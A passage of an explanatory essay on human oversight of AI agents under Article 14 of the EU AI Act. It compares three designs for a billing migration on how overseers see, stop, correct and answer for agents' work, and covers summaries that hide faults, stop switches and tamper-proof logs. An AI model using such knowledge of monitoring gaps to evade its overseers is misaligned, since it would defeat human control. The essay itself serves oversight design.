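The first three are about seeing, the fourth is about correcting, and the last is about stopping. Most of the rules on responsibility are in other articles. Article 26, for example, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

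These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

Article 14 does not prescribe either design or require a person to approve every action. A centrally controlled system could easily provide the required stop button. Monitoring would be harder if the overseer saw only the orchestrator's summaries, since she could hardly detect a fault they left out. The provider would need to give her access to the underlying record and some training in when to distrust the summaries.

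In a system of peer agents, the overseer may see more of the original work but have no single control that stops all the agents. Stopping five agents at different moments could leave records half converted, which is not a safe state. The provider would have to add a shared stop that lets each agent finish or undo its current step. If the agents belong to different companies, those companies would also have to agree on who counts as the provider of the whole system.

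The act requires distributed trust in one case. When a system for identifying people at a distance, such as by their faces, finds a match, at least two competent people must normally confirm it separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently thought one overseer with the power to stop the system was not enough here.

### The four tests in the billing migration

The billing migration is probably not high-risk under the act, because moving accounts between programs is not a listed use. It might become high-risk if the agents also judged customers' creditworthiness. The firm has its own reasons to apply the tests either way, and it could compare three designs.

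| Test | Orchestrator alone | Five peers | Orchestrator with separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | A manager reads the orchestrator's summary | Someone has to combine five logs | The platform keeps a log that no agent can edit, and an engineer reads random parts of it |
| Stop | Halting the orchestrator may leave workers running | Someone has to halt all five | One switch cancels every agent's access, and the invoice program checks permission again before sending |
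| Correct | The orchestrator reassigns the work, perhaps with the same misunderstanding | One agent's repair may undo another's | Engineers restore the earlier code, and one who took no part approves changes to invoices |
| Answer | The head of billing, if the firm has said so | Nobody in particular | The head of billing for the whole, and the engineer for her own review |

Suppose the agents misread the 300 Canadian accounts and prepare invoices in US dollars. With the orchestrator alone, the manager sees a summary listing 300 accounts as converted and has no reason to look further. With the five peers, one agent may notice the error and fix only its own share of the accounts, leaving the other invoices wrong. In the third design, a comparison with last month's invoices flags the accounts, and the separate engineer can block the change before any invoices go out.

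The third design costs more, and its protection depends on the engineer's attention. It still has a central point of failure, because an attacker who controlled the platform could change the log and disable the switch. The firm could reduce that risk by sending a copy of the log to a system that the billing team doesn't run.

The firm can run the second test before the migration starts by having an agent attempt a forbidden but harmless change on the test copy, without warning the manager, and timing how long it takes someone to notice and halt the work. If that takes three hours and invoices go out after one hour, the firm can improve its alerts or hold invoices for a day.

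The firm should also write down what each person answers for. An engineer who approves changes to invoices can reasonably answer for that review. If the firm also makes her responsible for the payment system, which she can neither see nor stop, her only role in that system is to take the blame when it fails.
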